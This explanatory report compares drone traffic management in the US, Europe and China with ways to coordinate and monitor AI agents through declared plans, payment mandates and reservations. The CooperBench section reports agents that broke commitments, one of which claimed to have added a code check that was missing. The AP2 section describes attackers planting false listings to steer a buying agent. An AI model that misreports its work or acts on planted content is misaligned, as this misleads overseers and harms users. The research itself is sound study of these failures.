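The Dallas system uses the ASTM standard, which defines a conflict as an overlap between flight plans. A count of zero conflicts means the software worked and the suppliers followed the procedure. This is an achievement for competitors exchanging data automatically, but it does not establish how far apart the drones flew. Two drones could drift out of their planned airspace and nearly collide without their plans conflicting.

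The results also lack a comparison, because nobody flew the same routes without UTM to see how often plans would have overlapped. The companies could partly make up for this by reporting how many plans overlapped at first and had to change. That number would show how many overlaps the system prevented and, if it were small, that chance would have kept most of the drones apart anyway. The companies could also report the delays, longer routes and cancelled deliveries that the changes caused.

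Even if the count is accurate, 8,000 flights are too few to rule out a fairly high conflict rate. Suppose each flight has the same independent chance *p* of a conflict. The chance of seeing no conflicts in 8,000 flights is then:

(1 − *p*)^8,000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.00037, or roughly 1 in 2,700. The results are therefore compatible with any conflict rate up to that limit, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 5,000 flights a day nationally, the upper limit would mean nearly two conflicts a day.

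The true limit is probably higher, because the flights were not independent. They took place at the same two sites and used the same few companies' software. A fault in that software could cause many conflicts in one afternoon after months with none. Results from two suburbs are also weak evidence about a city where ten operators compete for the same routes.

Evidence about collisions would take much longer to collect. The NASA-led team that studied live monitoring used a target collision probability of 1 in 10 million. By the same arithmetic, operators would need about 30 million flights without a collision to show that the rate per flight was below this target. At 5,000 flights a day, that would take more than 16 years. Regulators therefore have to rely on safety analysis and simulation as well as flight records. They would learn more from counts of near misses and departures from plans,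 which happen more often than collisions.

In its proposed rule for BVLOS flights, the FAA concludes from the evaluation that industry can "effectively self govern many aspects" of setting up and running UTM, and attributes this to the companies' commitment to a common standard. Participation in Dallas, which had reached 17 service providers and operators by January 2026, is evidence that companies can cooperate. Dallas is weaker evidence that they can discipline one another, because the published results do not describe any participant breaking the rules.

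### Aircraft outside the system

UTM in Dallas separates drones only from other drones whose operators take part, and most hobbyists have no reason to join. The FAA estimates there were about 1.55 million active recreational drones in 2025, with low and high estimates of 0.41 million and 1.93 million. Hobbyists generally have to keep their drones in sight, so they can look out for other aircraft, but a delivery company's UTM supplier has no flight plans to check for hobbyists who haven't joined.

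The gap involving crewed aircraft is more serious, because a collision with one could kill people on board. Helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, where drones also fly. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) examined how drones detect and avoid crewed aircraft. GAO interviewed FAA officials and about two dozen organisations, visited the Dallas area and analysed applications for permission to fly BVLOS. The interviewees do not represent the whole industry, so their opinions are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common those problems are.

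By December 2025, the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Most operators with these waivers rely on ADS-B In, a receiver on the drone or on the ground that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B Out. At one company GAO met with, staff in an operations centre watch for nearby aircraft and direct the drones away from them. Some drones also have software that can avoid other aircraft automatically.

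This works only if the other aircraft is broadcasting. The FAA generally requires ADS-B Out in certain controlled airspace, but crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and outside that airspace do not need it. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power it. The FAA can also let police and military aircraft fly sensitive missions without broadcasting. Drone operators have other ways to detect these aircraft, each with drawbacks:

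| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Can detect equipped aircraft miles away and gives their position and speed | Misses aircraft that do not broadcast; hills can block the signal |
| Cameras | Can look in every direction | Have trouble distinguishing aircraft from birds; clouds can interfere |
| Microphones | Can identify types of aircraft by the sound of their engines and propellers | Pick up wind and road traffic; work best in quiet, remote places |
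| Ground radar | Works day and night | Can have a short range and is hard to move |

Groups representing private pilots told GAO that combining ADS-B In with another method would be safest. FAA officials agreed that a second method would help if the first failed, for example because someone was jamming GPS. A drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone bigger and heavier, and therefore more dangerous if it hits an aircraft. Both points are sound, so extra sensors make a collision less likely but more damaging.

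The alternative is to make more crewed aircraft visible to drones. The FAA had written standards for a simpler beacon, but no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the cost. In 2024, the FAA tested ADS-B devices that a pilot could carry into the cockpit. The device's position, its orientation and the aircraft's construction could each weaken the signal, and these losses could compound. Some private pilots also do not want the FAA or the police to track them. One group said its members worried that the authorities would use the signals to enforce noise rules.

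Remote ID is a poor substitute. A researcher told GAO that the range varies greatly between Remote ID beacons, even among those that meet FAA standards. The pilot of a crewed aircraft could in principle pick up a drone's signal and steer away, but some beacons might reach only a fraction of the distance needed to give enough warning.

The FAA eventually wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically, and it aims to have the first parts of such a system working by about 2035. In its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), the agency says it intends to move away from airspace that "accommodates the least equipped users." GAO found that the FAA's plans did not assign responsibilities or set technical milestones for communication between drones and other aircraft. It recommended that the FAA add both, and the Department of Transportation agreed. Congress has asked for an integrated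 plan for the future airspace by May 2027.

### The proposed rules for BVLOS flights and service suppliers

Drone operators in the United States still need individual permission to fly BVLOS. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports on an official audit that counted 1,229 approvals in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023. Unlike GAO's count of waivers, these figures include operations under exemptions and air carrier certificates. Forecasts exceeded 1 million by 2027, which would be hard to handle case by case.

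The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace much of this process with general rules. GAO notes that it would require drones on BVLOS flights to detect and avoid other aircraft. According to CANSO, it would also require drones to coordinate their plans over populated areas. Companies in Dallas now coordinate plans under a special evaluation, and the rule would make this a legal duty in populated areas.

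The most disputed part of the proposal is who must give way. Under the current Part 107 rules, small drones must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a drone that broadcasts its position would have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not. Ryan lists several exceptions, including aircraft taking off or landing at airports and heliports, and aircraft over the most densely populated areas. The FAA also plans to define a cheap portable device that pilots could carry to keep their right of way.

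This would give pilots a reason to broadcast, and it would spare drone operators from having to detect every glider. But pilots cannot give way to a drone they haven't noticed, and a small drone is hard to see from a moving aircraft. The FAA itself raised a similar concern about an advisory committee's recommendation that unequipped crewed aircraft yield to drones. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep basing right of way on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require BVLOS drones to detect all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. AOPA's version is safer for pilots if sensors can meet the requirement, but GAO's findings suggest that they can't yet do so reliably in all conditions.

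A companion set of rules, Part 146, would govern firms that provide automated data services to drone operators, including UTM suppliers. The FAA currently accepts suppliers through the interim Near-Term Approval Process. It told the auditors that it expected to introduce certification based on standards agreed by industry. Certification would give the FAA firmer authority over suppliers that perform badly.

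Both parts of the FAA's rule on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) are late. Congress told the FAA to propose the rule by September 2024, but the agency didn't do so until August 2025. In January 2026, it reopened public comment on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, and was still there when Congress's December 7 deadline passed, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade group, urged the government to publish both parts because operators had built their plans around the timetable. It also wanted the rule to explain how companies with existing waivers would move to the new system.

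### Europe's U-space

The European Union started with the rules. Under Regulation 2021/664, each member state can designate areas as U-space airspace, where drones may fly only with the support of certified service suppliers. EASA's *What is a U-space airspace?* explains that a supplier must be able to provide at least four services:

- Network identification, which shares drones' identities and positions over the internet.
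- Geo-awareness, which tells operators about airspace limits and restrictions.
- Flight authorisation, which checks a planned flight and approves it.
- Traffic information, which warns operators about other aircraft nearby.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, certifies suppliers that offer services across Europe. A certified supplier can work in any U-space airspace in the EU. The regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires member states to publish the boundaries of each airspace, the requirements for flying there and a list of certified suppliers. This information is part of the common information services, a shared source of data that all suppliers use. A country may appoint a single organisation to run these services.

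U-space covers much that the Dallas system leaves out. EASA's *What are the applicable U-space regulations?* describes two companion regulations on crewed aircraft. Regulation 2021/666 requires crewed aircraft to be electronically visible in U-space airspace. Regulation 2021/665 lets air traffic control change the boundaries of U-space airspace within controlled areas to keep crewed aircraft and drones apart. As written, the two regulations close much of the gap GAO identified in the United States.

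These rules have had little to apply to. CANSO, a trade body, wrote in 2026 that Europe "still has no designated U-Space," though national authorities or EASA would be better placed to confirm this. EASA certified its first supplier, ANRA Technologies, only in May 2025, after an evaluation that took nearly two years, according to RotorHub's *EASA issues first U-space service provider certification to ANRA Technologies*. AIN's *EASA Certifies First U-space ATM Service Provider For Uncrewed Aircraft* (2025) adds that ANRA still needed approval from national regulators and air navigation service providers before it could start work in several countries. National authorities can also certify suppliers that don't operate across the EU, so EASA's certificates alone don't show how many certified suppliers Europe has.

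By May 2026, Spain's air navigation service provider, ENAIRE, had developed a digital U-space platform but had not yet obtained certification or begun service. It planned to become both the country's sole provider of common information and a supplier to drone operators. CANSO states that a single common information provider cannot also be a supplier, because that would effectively create a national monopoly. It is unclear how Spain intends to reconcile the two roles.

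Part of the delay comes from how many steps depend on one another. Suppliers have little reason to pay for a two-year evaluation if there is no airspace in which to sell their services, and governments have little reason to designate airspace if there are no certified suppliers, since nobody could legally fly there. In Dallas, companies making deliveries started with one service, comparing flight plans, and the FAA accepted suppliers for that service alone, whereas the European rules require four services at once.

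Negron blames the top-down approach, and argues that Europe has everything it needs but has not "found the right recipe yet." He works for a company that helped design the American system, so he is hardly neutral. Demand may also explain part of the gap, because delivery companies in Dallas had customers waiting. Nobody has tried both approaches under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of Europe's delay is due to its rules.

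A reduced version of U-space now being proposed, called U-space Light, would let operators use automated maps to reduce risks while the full network of suppliers develops. UTM in the United States began similarly, with LAANC offering map-based permission years before drones shared flight plans in daily service.

### China's state platform

China made the shared system a state responsibility. The State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly issued the Interim Regulations on the Administration of Unmanned Aircraft Flights, which took effect on January 1, 2024. The regulations provide for one national platform to supervise drones and serve their operators, and they require owners of civil drones to register under their real names.

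Pilots of all drones except micro drones, the smallest class, must make sure that the drone sends its identification data to the platform during flight. Micro, light and small drones must broadcast their identification locally. China therefore requires something close to the combination of broadcast and network Remote ID that the FAA proposed in 2019 and then abandoned.

Getting permission to fly can take longer than in the United States. To use controlled airspace, which includes everything more than 120 metres above the ground, an operator normally has to apply by noon the day before the flight, and the authorities must decide by nine that evening. Micro, light and small drones generally need no such approval in airspace opened to them.

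Because the state compels operators to report, it does not have to attract them to its platform with an immediate benefit, as LAANC did, or wait for competitors to agree on a standard. It also gains a central record of who flew where, which is what critics of network Remote ID in the United States wanted to prevent. But a drone still does not appear on the platform if someone breaks the law by building it without a transmitter or disabling the one it came with.

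## Can AI agents declare their plans and be checked against them?

Declaring plans is useful for AI agents when software can compare them exactly, for example to see whether two agents will edit the same file or whether a purchase exceeds a spending limit. But declared plans miss many conflicts of meaning, and a coding agent often doesn't know what it will change until it starts work. In one 2026 experiment, reserving code in advance made conflicting tasks nine times as likely to succeed, mainly by making the agents take turns. Checks work best when whoever controls a resource makes them before an action takes effect. Payment companies, for example, can check a purchase against signed limits on what an agent may buy.

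### What plays the part of airspace

Drone operators can reserve blocks of airspace because software can tell from a few numbers whether two blocks overlap. AI agents share several resources that can be reserved in a similar way.

| Shared resource | What an agent can declare | When claims conflict | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | The lines it will change | Two agents want the same lines | Repository owner |
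| Stock item | The item and quantity | The claims exceed the stock | Shop |
| Booking slot | The room, start time and end time | Two bookings overlap | Venue |
| Spending limit | The payee and maximum amount | Purchases exceed the limit | Payment company |
| Request quota | The number of requests a minute | The total exceeds what the server allows | Website |

A booking slot is the closest match to a block of airspace. Stock, money and requests can run out, but they don't overlap, so a hundred agents can each buy a kettle without conflict if the shop has a hundred.

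Most of these resources don't need anything like the DSS, the index that helps drone suppliers find each other's plans, because one party already controls each resource. For example, a theatre's website can hold a seat for ten minutes while a person or an agent pays. The hold has to expire because an agent can easily claim far more than it will use.

Sharing plans is more useful when a task needs resources from several owners. Suppose two agents each need the last seat on a flight and the last room in a hotel. If one holds the seat and the other holds the room, neither agent can finish, and neither the airline nor the hotel can see why.

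Other conflicts have no boundary that an agent could declare. Suppose one agent has to make a shop's website load faster and another has to make it more attractive. The first removes large photographs and the second puts them back. Even if they took turns editing each file, they could undo each other's work indefinitely.

Agents can also cause harm together even when no two of them conflict. If thousands of agents are told to sell the same stock when its price falls by 5%, each agent may stay within its owner's limits, but together their sales push the price down further.

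*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a collective problem of this kind in a market that Microsoft researchers simulated. Using invented data about Mexican restaurants and building contractors, some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. They could search, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. Leading models came close to the best possible overall outcome only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. An agent that accepts the first offer within its budget has kept to its plan, but if every agent does so, businesses have little reason to improve what they sell.

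### Two coding agents and one file

Code is a good place to test declared plans because overlapping edits are common and researchers can merge the agents' changes to see whether the result works. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub and found conflicting text in 27.67% of them. It did not compare these with changes by human programmers, so it is unclear whether agents cause more conflicts than people do.

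*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents declare their changes before making them. Suppose agent A is adding discount codes to an online shop's software while agent B adds gift cards. Both plan to change the file that calculates the bill.

1. Both agents state which saved version of the code they are starting from. Agent A declares that it will change lines 40 to 80 of the billing file and may also need to change the tax file. The coordinating software finds no other plans and lets it start.
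2. Agent B declares lines 70 to 110 of the billing file. The software detects that both agents want lines 70 to 80, so it can make agent B wait or ask it for a new plan.
3. Agent B re-plans. It will put most of the gift-card code in a new file and change only lines 100 to 110 of the billing file. The plans no longer overlap, so both agents can work at once.
4. Agent A finds that it does need the tax file. Declaring a possible change did not reserve the file, so the software checks the request against agent B's current plan before allowing it.
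5. Agent B tries to edit line 75. The software carries out all edits on the agents' behalf, so it can refuse this one.
6. Before merging the work, the software checks that the actual changes stayed within the declared lines.

The first three steps closely resemble how drone suppliers compare flight plans. The fifth step goes further, because a drone's supplier can detect a departure from the plan but cannot always prevent it.

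### A conflict that reserving files misses

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested a case in which two agents never touch the same file. One agent changes how a program stores invoices, replacing the field "amount", in dollars, with "amountCents", in cents. The other agent works from the old description and writes code that adds up the invoices. The two changes merge without warning, but the code for the total doesn't work because it uses a field that no longer exists.

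To catch this, agents have to declare what they rely on as well as what they will change. Muku's planner compares both lists before work starts. It tells the second agent about the new field and merges the first agent's change first. With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged code worked in all 15 runs with the planner and in none of the 15 without it. With the planner, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in five of five runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five, and neither succeeded without it.

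Muku also tried warning the second agent that a teammate might be editing a relevant file. None of those runs succeeded with any of the three models. This comparison favours the planner, because the warning was deliberately vague while the planner explained exactly what would change. The planner was also given accurate lists of files and dependencies, and Muku leaves producing those lists automatically to future work.

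*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on a live group of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of some software, and another had to make a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second copied the service before it was repaired. They changed different things and both reported success, but the copy still had the fault and was due to receive real users' traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version.

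The mistake came from what the agents read, so reserving what they write could not have prevented it. Agents could declare everything they read, but they often search whole repositories, and almost every plan would then overlap with every other. The information can also go out of date while a model is still working out what to do. *Position* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems should treat this risk as a priority. Drone planning avoids most of this, because another flight's plan matters only where the two flights' blocks overlap.

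### Agents that coordinate by talking

Agents could instead agree on plans in ordinary language. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same code, and the two could message each other at any time. The two features were always compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions for them conflicted when written separately.

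Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. MiniMax-M2 had a similar gap. Two Qwen models had smaller gaps but did much worse when working alone. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages helped agents avoid merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, against 51.5% when it did not. But pairs that could exchange messages were not significantly more likely to complete the task than pairs that could not. One pair divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

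Agents also failed to do what they had said they would. In a manual review of 50 failures, the researchers attributed 32% to broken commitments and 42% to agents that did not take their partner's stated plan into account. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later said it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working on a separate copy of the code and had no way to find out.

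*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the CooperBench tasks as broken. If no agent could have passed those tasks, the 25% success rate would rise to about 35% on the remaining 469. The single agent's rate would rise in the same proportion, so the gap would remain.

Relic, their own system, passed 371 of those 469 tasks, or 79.1%. It turns recurring problems into rules that software enforces, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code. On 47 tasks that allowed a comparison using the same model, Relic's pairs passed 28 and a single agent passed 26. Relic therefore removed the penalty for working together, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence that two agents are better than one.

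Du and colleagues also tested whether agents need enforcement or just good instructions. They gave rules from earlier projects to new agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents' software behaved correctly in 25.4% of test cases without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them, and 41.2% when software also enforced them, so reading the rules produced more than half of the gain.

Newer models may coordinate better in larger groups. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on tasks in a physical setting, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. Weaker models got much worse as teams grew, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, which had the best overall score (84.8%), stayed fairly stable.

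### Reserving code before the work starts

The closest test of drone-style reservations for agents is Nikolaev's follow-up study of *Claim Plane* (2026). It used 30 pairs of CooperBench features, half of them labelled as conflicting. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the declarations and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. The study ran each pair three times under each of four arrangements, for 360 runs in total.

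| Arrangement | Conflicting pairs that passed | Other pairs that passed | Runs in which agents took turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 3 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 0 of 90 |
| Reserve every declared change | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 87 of 90 |
| Reserve definite changes only | 15 of 45 | 5 of 45 | 36 of 90 |
| Always take turns | 27 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 90 of 90 |

Reserving every declared change was as reliable as always taking turns because the agents nearly always ended up taking turns anyway, since their declarations were so broad that even compatible tasks seemed to overlap. Nikolaev estimated that it also saved no time, averaging 188 seconds a run compared with 181 when the agents always took turns and 134 without coordination.

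Reserving only the definite changes let more agents work at once, but the software stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to make an edit it had not declared. In 45 of those runs, the agent had declared the right file but not the right lines. Drone operators must similarly choose how large a block of airspace to reserve, but they can usually plan the route before take-off, while a coding agent discovers much of what it has to change while working.

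Nikolaev proposes to remedy this by letting agents amend their plans as they work and rechecking the plans each time. This seems more promising than asking for better predictions, but the study did not test it. The results are also uncertain because the 30 pairs came from only seven tasks in three Python projects, and one fairly cheap model wrote all the code.

### One purchase, from mandate to check

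Declared plans may work better for payments than for code, because a user can often set a price limit before the agent starts. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, lets an agent complete a purchase after the user has left. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing AP2 to the alliance, an industry standards group. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing its payment standards.

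AP2's version of a flight plan is a mandate, a signed record of what the user allows. An open mandate sets limits in advance, while a closed mandate approves one specific purchase. Each has a checkout version, which covers the goods, and a payment version, which covers the money. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of limited-edition gold trainers. The purchase works as follows:

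1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair in women's size 9, from one named shop, for no more than $200.
2. A trusted screen shows these limits to the user, who approves them, for example with a face scan. The signed mandates last an hour and contain the agent's public key, so that a different agent can't use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout record for one pair at $199.
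4. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase. Both contain a code calculated from the checkout record, so they are not valid for any other basket.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the user's payment details, checks the payment mandates. The price is under $200 and the shop is the one the user named, so it issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the basket against the user's limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token is for this checkout.
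7. The payment processor and the shop return signed receipts.

The credential provider would have had to refuse a price of $201, and the shop would have had to reject the basket if the agent had added socks. A dishonest shop might skip that check to make a sale, but the signed records could serve as evidence in a dispute.

These checks are stronger than conformance monitoring for drones because they happen before any money moves and companies other than the agent's can carry them out. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checking, even if a company uses AI for the rest of its role. But it allows one company to play several or all of the roles, which could recreate the problem of drone suppliers monitoring their own customers.

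A mandate can also be only as precise as the limits AP2 can express. One example request in the documentation is for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to check, but "close to the main stage" is not one of AP2's standard limits, so the agent would have to turn it into a list of acceptable tickets for the user to approve. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can ask the user to come back and confirm.

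*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) shows that valid signatures do not guarantee that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. AP2 protects a mandate after someone signs it, but not the product listings and messages that lead the agent to choose an item. An attacker who plants false information in a listing could get the agent to buy the wrong product while every signature remains valid. The researchers identified 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so their results show weaknesses in the design but do not measure how often fraud occurs.

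Attackers may also try to reuse a valid mandate or apply it in the wrong context. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses this problem. Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against reuse.

A mandate covers the purchase but not how the agent uses what it bought. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats permission to use something as a separate decision from permission to buy it. For example, if a user let an agent spend $50 on rented computing power, the payment checks would not limit which programs the agent ran on it.

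Card payments do not routinely include information about what a customer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to get this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Monitoring an agent against its plan

The aggregate check on whether plans are realistic is the part of conformance monitoring that carries over most easily to AI agents. A repository owner could count how often an agent tries to edit something it hasn't declared. In Nikolaev's experiment, that happened in about half of the runs that reserved only definite changes. In one of Muku's tests, none of five agents edited files they had been told to avoid, but their instructions were simple and the sample was tiny. These counts could help an owner decide which agents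 to trust with narrow reservations.

Live monitoring is harder to copy, partly because an agent has no single position. A drone's supplier needs only a location and a time to know how far the drone has strayed. An agent can stay within its files, budget and request quota while doing the wrong thing. Even within one file, an edit's distance from a declared section doesn't show how much damage it could do. A third of the undeclared edits in Nikolaev's study for which line numbers were available were within ten lines of a declared section, but a nearby edit that changes one line from dollars to cents can matter more than one that tidies up 200 lines elsewhere.

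The agent or its company may also hold the records that a monitor needs. An agent's own report of its work is not enough, as the missing check in CooperBench showed. Records from whoever controls the resource, such as the shop, the repository or the payment company, are better. Nikolaev's design makes every edit pass through software that the agents do not control, though the protection is weaker if a coding program lets agents edit files directly. Each resource owner also sees only part of what an agent does. Ten shops could each approve a $100 purchase without knowing about the others, so an overall budget needs a payment company that keeps a running total.

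Speed is the most serious problem. Muku ran simulations in which between 2 and 32 agents changed the same file at once. Planning prevented every conflict, but warnings prevented none, regardless of the number of agents, because each warning arrived after the edit. A drone operator some distance away may have time to react to a warning, but an agent can finish an action before anyone reads the warning.

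Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to repair the damage instead. Before an agent changes anything, its tool must register a way to undo the change. If two agents' actions interfere, the software notifies the affected agent, which decides whether its work is still valid and redoes only the parts that aren't valid. The software reverses changes that happened in the wrong order. On ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials. CoAgent came within 5% of the reliability of agents taking turns and was 1.4 times as fast.

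The researchers compared this with two standard database methods. When agents had to lock whatever they were using, they were barely faster than when they took turns. When they worked freely and started again after a conflict, they were slower than when they took turns and used 83% more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). A drone supplier whose plan the DSS rejects loses only a few seconds of planning, but an agent that has to start again may lose many minutes of finished work.

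CoAgent depends on agents judging correctly whether a change affects them. Agents using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, misjudged this in 5% of trials. CoAgent also depends on actions being reversible. Software can restore an old setting on a server, but it can't recall an email that someone has read or make a leaked password secret again. Irreversible actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them, even if it has to wait.

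## Who should run and pay for the shared systems?

In the United States, the companies that use UTM run it themselves under a shared contract, and the FAA decides whether to accept each supplier. This arrangement has worked so far, but it has not settled who should go first when airspace is crowded. The collapse of Altitude Angel, a British traffic-management firm, shows how hard it is to fund such services before there is much traffic. Standards bodies and foundations host many of the shared protocols for AI agents, but private companies such as Cloudflare run the checks that determine which agents reach a website. Agent operators also have less reason than drone operators to join a shared system, except when they want to make payments.

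### What the FAA and operators had to settle

In November 2023, while planning the Dallas evaluation, the FAA gave drone operators a list of unsettled policy questions. They included who would own the DSS (the index that suppliers use to find each other's flight plans) and the server that issues access tokens, how suppliers would qualify, and which flights would get priority.

Suppliers cannot exchange plans without a token, so whoever runs the token server can shut a company out. A month later, the FAA suggested that industry agree on how to run the server and then ask the agency to concur. The FAA wanted to be able to audit the server, and for both itself and the host to be able to revoke a supplier's access. It also recommended that suppliers sign their messages, so that if two suppliers' records disagreed after an incident, the signatures would show who had sent what.

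Industry answered most of these questions with a contract adapted from a template by the Global UTM Association (GUTMA), a trade body. According to Unmanned Airspace's *GUTMA releases USS data sharing and governance agreement template*, the Swiss aviation regulator led the task force that wrote the template, and the FAA took part alongside Wing, Zipline and other companies.

Every supplier that signs the US agreement is represented on two committees. Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025) explains that the operational committee handles administration and admits newcomers, while the technical committee develops new features. The agreement also covers disputes. The FAA and NASA attend only as observers, according to ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), which the US government submitted. Twelve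 suppliers had signed by June 2025.

A newcomer signs the agreement and then has 60 days, with an automatic 30-day extension, to pass the automated tests. The FAA requires both the signed agreement and a passing test report before it continues its own review. A private contract has become a condition for government approval, which could let established companies keep out rivals. Automated tests limit this risk because they leave little room for judgement. *Approving UTM Services* quotes Jessica Brightman of the FAA as saying "you pass the test or you don't." The group's documents are also public. But existing members still decide how long newcomers get, and some newcomers have missed the deadline.

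Butterworth-Hayes, in *One year on*, reports that changing the agreement takes 90 days, and that the group has had to change it regularly as companies with different ideas about the system joined. Some suppliers' systems failed during qualification, which stopped other companies from getting new flights authorised. Participants said such failures were rare and that they dealt with them quickly.

The group has not fully settled two of the 2023 questions. The evaluation gave every flight the same priority, although the FAA had listed some that might need to go first, such as air ambulances, police flights and military operations. In September 2025, the US government still described both prioritisation and pooling copies of the DSS as future additions. Ownership of the DSS will matter less once several companies host connected copies, because no company will control the only copy.

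### How operators can game first come, first served

If all flights have equal priority, the operator that plans first keeps the airspace. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, argue that this rule works poorly once airspace is congested. They interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies, and found that most proposals let operators reserve airspace for free and cancel later. Under such proposals, operators would do best to reserve as much airspace as possible as early as they can.

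Suppose a route has room for 12 flights between 18:00 and 19:00. A delivery company usually gets six orders in that hour but occasionally gets ten, so it reserves ten slots at noon. A rival whose customers order 15 minutes ahead finds only two left. The first company then cancels four slots at the last minute, too late for anyone else to use them.

Even honest operators can waste airspace under this rule. A surveyor who could fly at any time of day might book early and block an urgent delivery. Operators could also act out of spite, for example by flying long detours to keep a competitor out of an area.

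A regulator could limit how many slots each operator may hold, but a delivery company might need thousands of flights a day and a hobbyist one a month. An operator could also get around the limit by registering under several names.

The EU planned to watch for manipulation and correct the rules afterwards. Seuken and colleagues doubt this would work, because manipulation can make the data look good. In cities where families rank the schools they want, many parents put first a school their child is likely to get into rather than the one they like best. The records then show that most children got their first choice, even though many parents preferred another school.

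### Tokens, fees and other alternatives

Seuken and colleagues discuss several other ways to allocate airspace:

| Method | How it would work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed routes | Drones follow a layout similar to a road network | Ignores operators' different needs, so it could cause traffic jams |
| Resale | Companies buy large areas and resell access | Gives the resellers a lot of power |
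| Tokens | A central body gives operators tokens to spend on flights | There is no good way to decide how many each operator gets |
| Fees | Operators pay more when they reserve more | Wealthy operators might dominate |

American food banks already use tokens to share out donated food. If drone operators got tokens based on what they said they needed, they would exaggerate their needs. If the number depended on how often they flew, they could make pointless flights to earn more, and a wedding photographer who makes a few valuable flights would get too few tokens. Letting operators buy extra tokens would turn the system into a market with money.

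Fees discourage over-booking more directly. Suppose the delivery company earns 50 cents per flight and each slot costs 20 cents, whether or not the company uses it. The company would gain from reserving a tenth slot only if it had more than a 40% chance of needing it, because 40% of 50 cents is 20 cents. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* recommends setting fees only as high as needed to give operators the right incentives, and at or near zero when there is plenty of room.

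Many people the researchers consulted worried that richer companies would always outbid others. The researchers reply that delivery companies make only cents per flight, so they have little reason to outbid a photographer who values one flight highly. The system could also return the revenue from bids to operators or give some operators' requests more weight.

The reply about small profits is less convincing if a company wants to drive out a competitor, because blocking a slot may then be worth far more than flying in it. A flat fee also wouldn't deter the photographer, who could reserve the whole hour for $2.40. The price would have to rise with demand. Fees might also conflict with the FAA's support for "an airspace that is free for all", if the agency meant free of charge.

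The researchers describe these options but don't test them. They note that a central system makes it easier to be fair and efficient, but that finding the best allocation can take too much computing in a large market. Dividing the work among many suppliers helps with the computing but makes it harder to design good incentives.

### Would AI agents make over-booking worse?

AI agents would probably make over-booking worse wherever reservations are free. One person could run a thousand agents, each holding a theatre seat for ten minutes, and replace them when the holds expired. A limit of two seats per agent would not prevent this. The theatre would have to limit the seats held by each person, which requires an ID system that reliably links agents to the people who run them.

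A deposit for each seat would work without IDs, because a thousand agents with one seat each would pay as much as one agent with a thousand seats. It would fail if every agent got its first seat free.

Agents may also claim too much without trying to game the system, as the coding agents in Nikolaev's experiment did. A first-come, first-served rule favours whoever has the fastest software.

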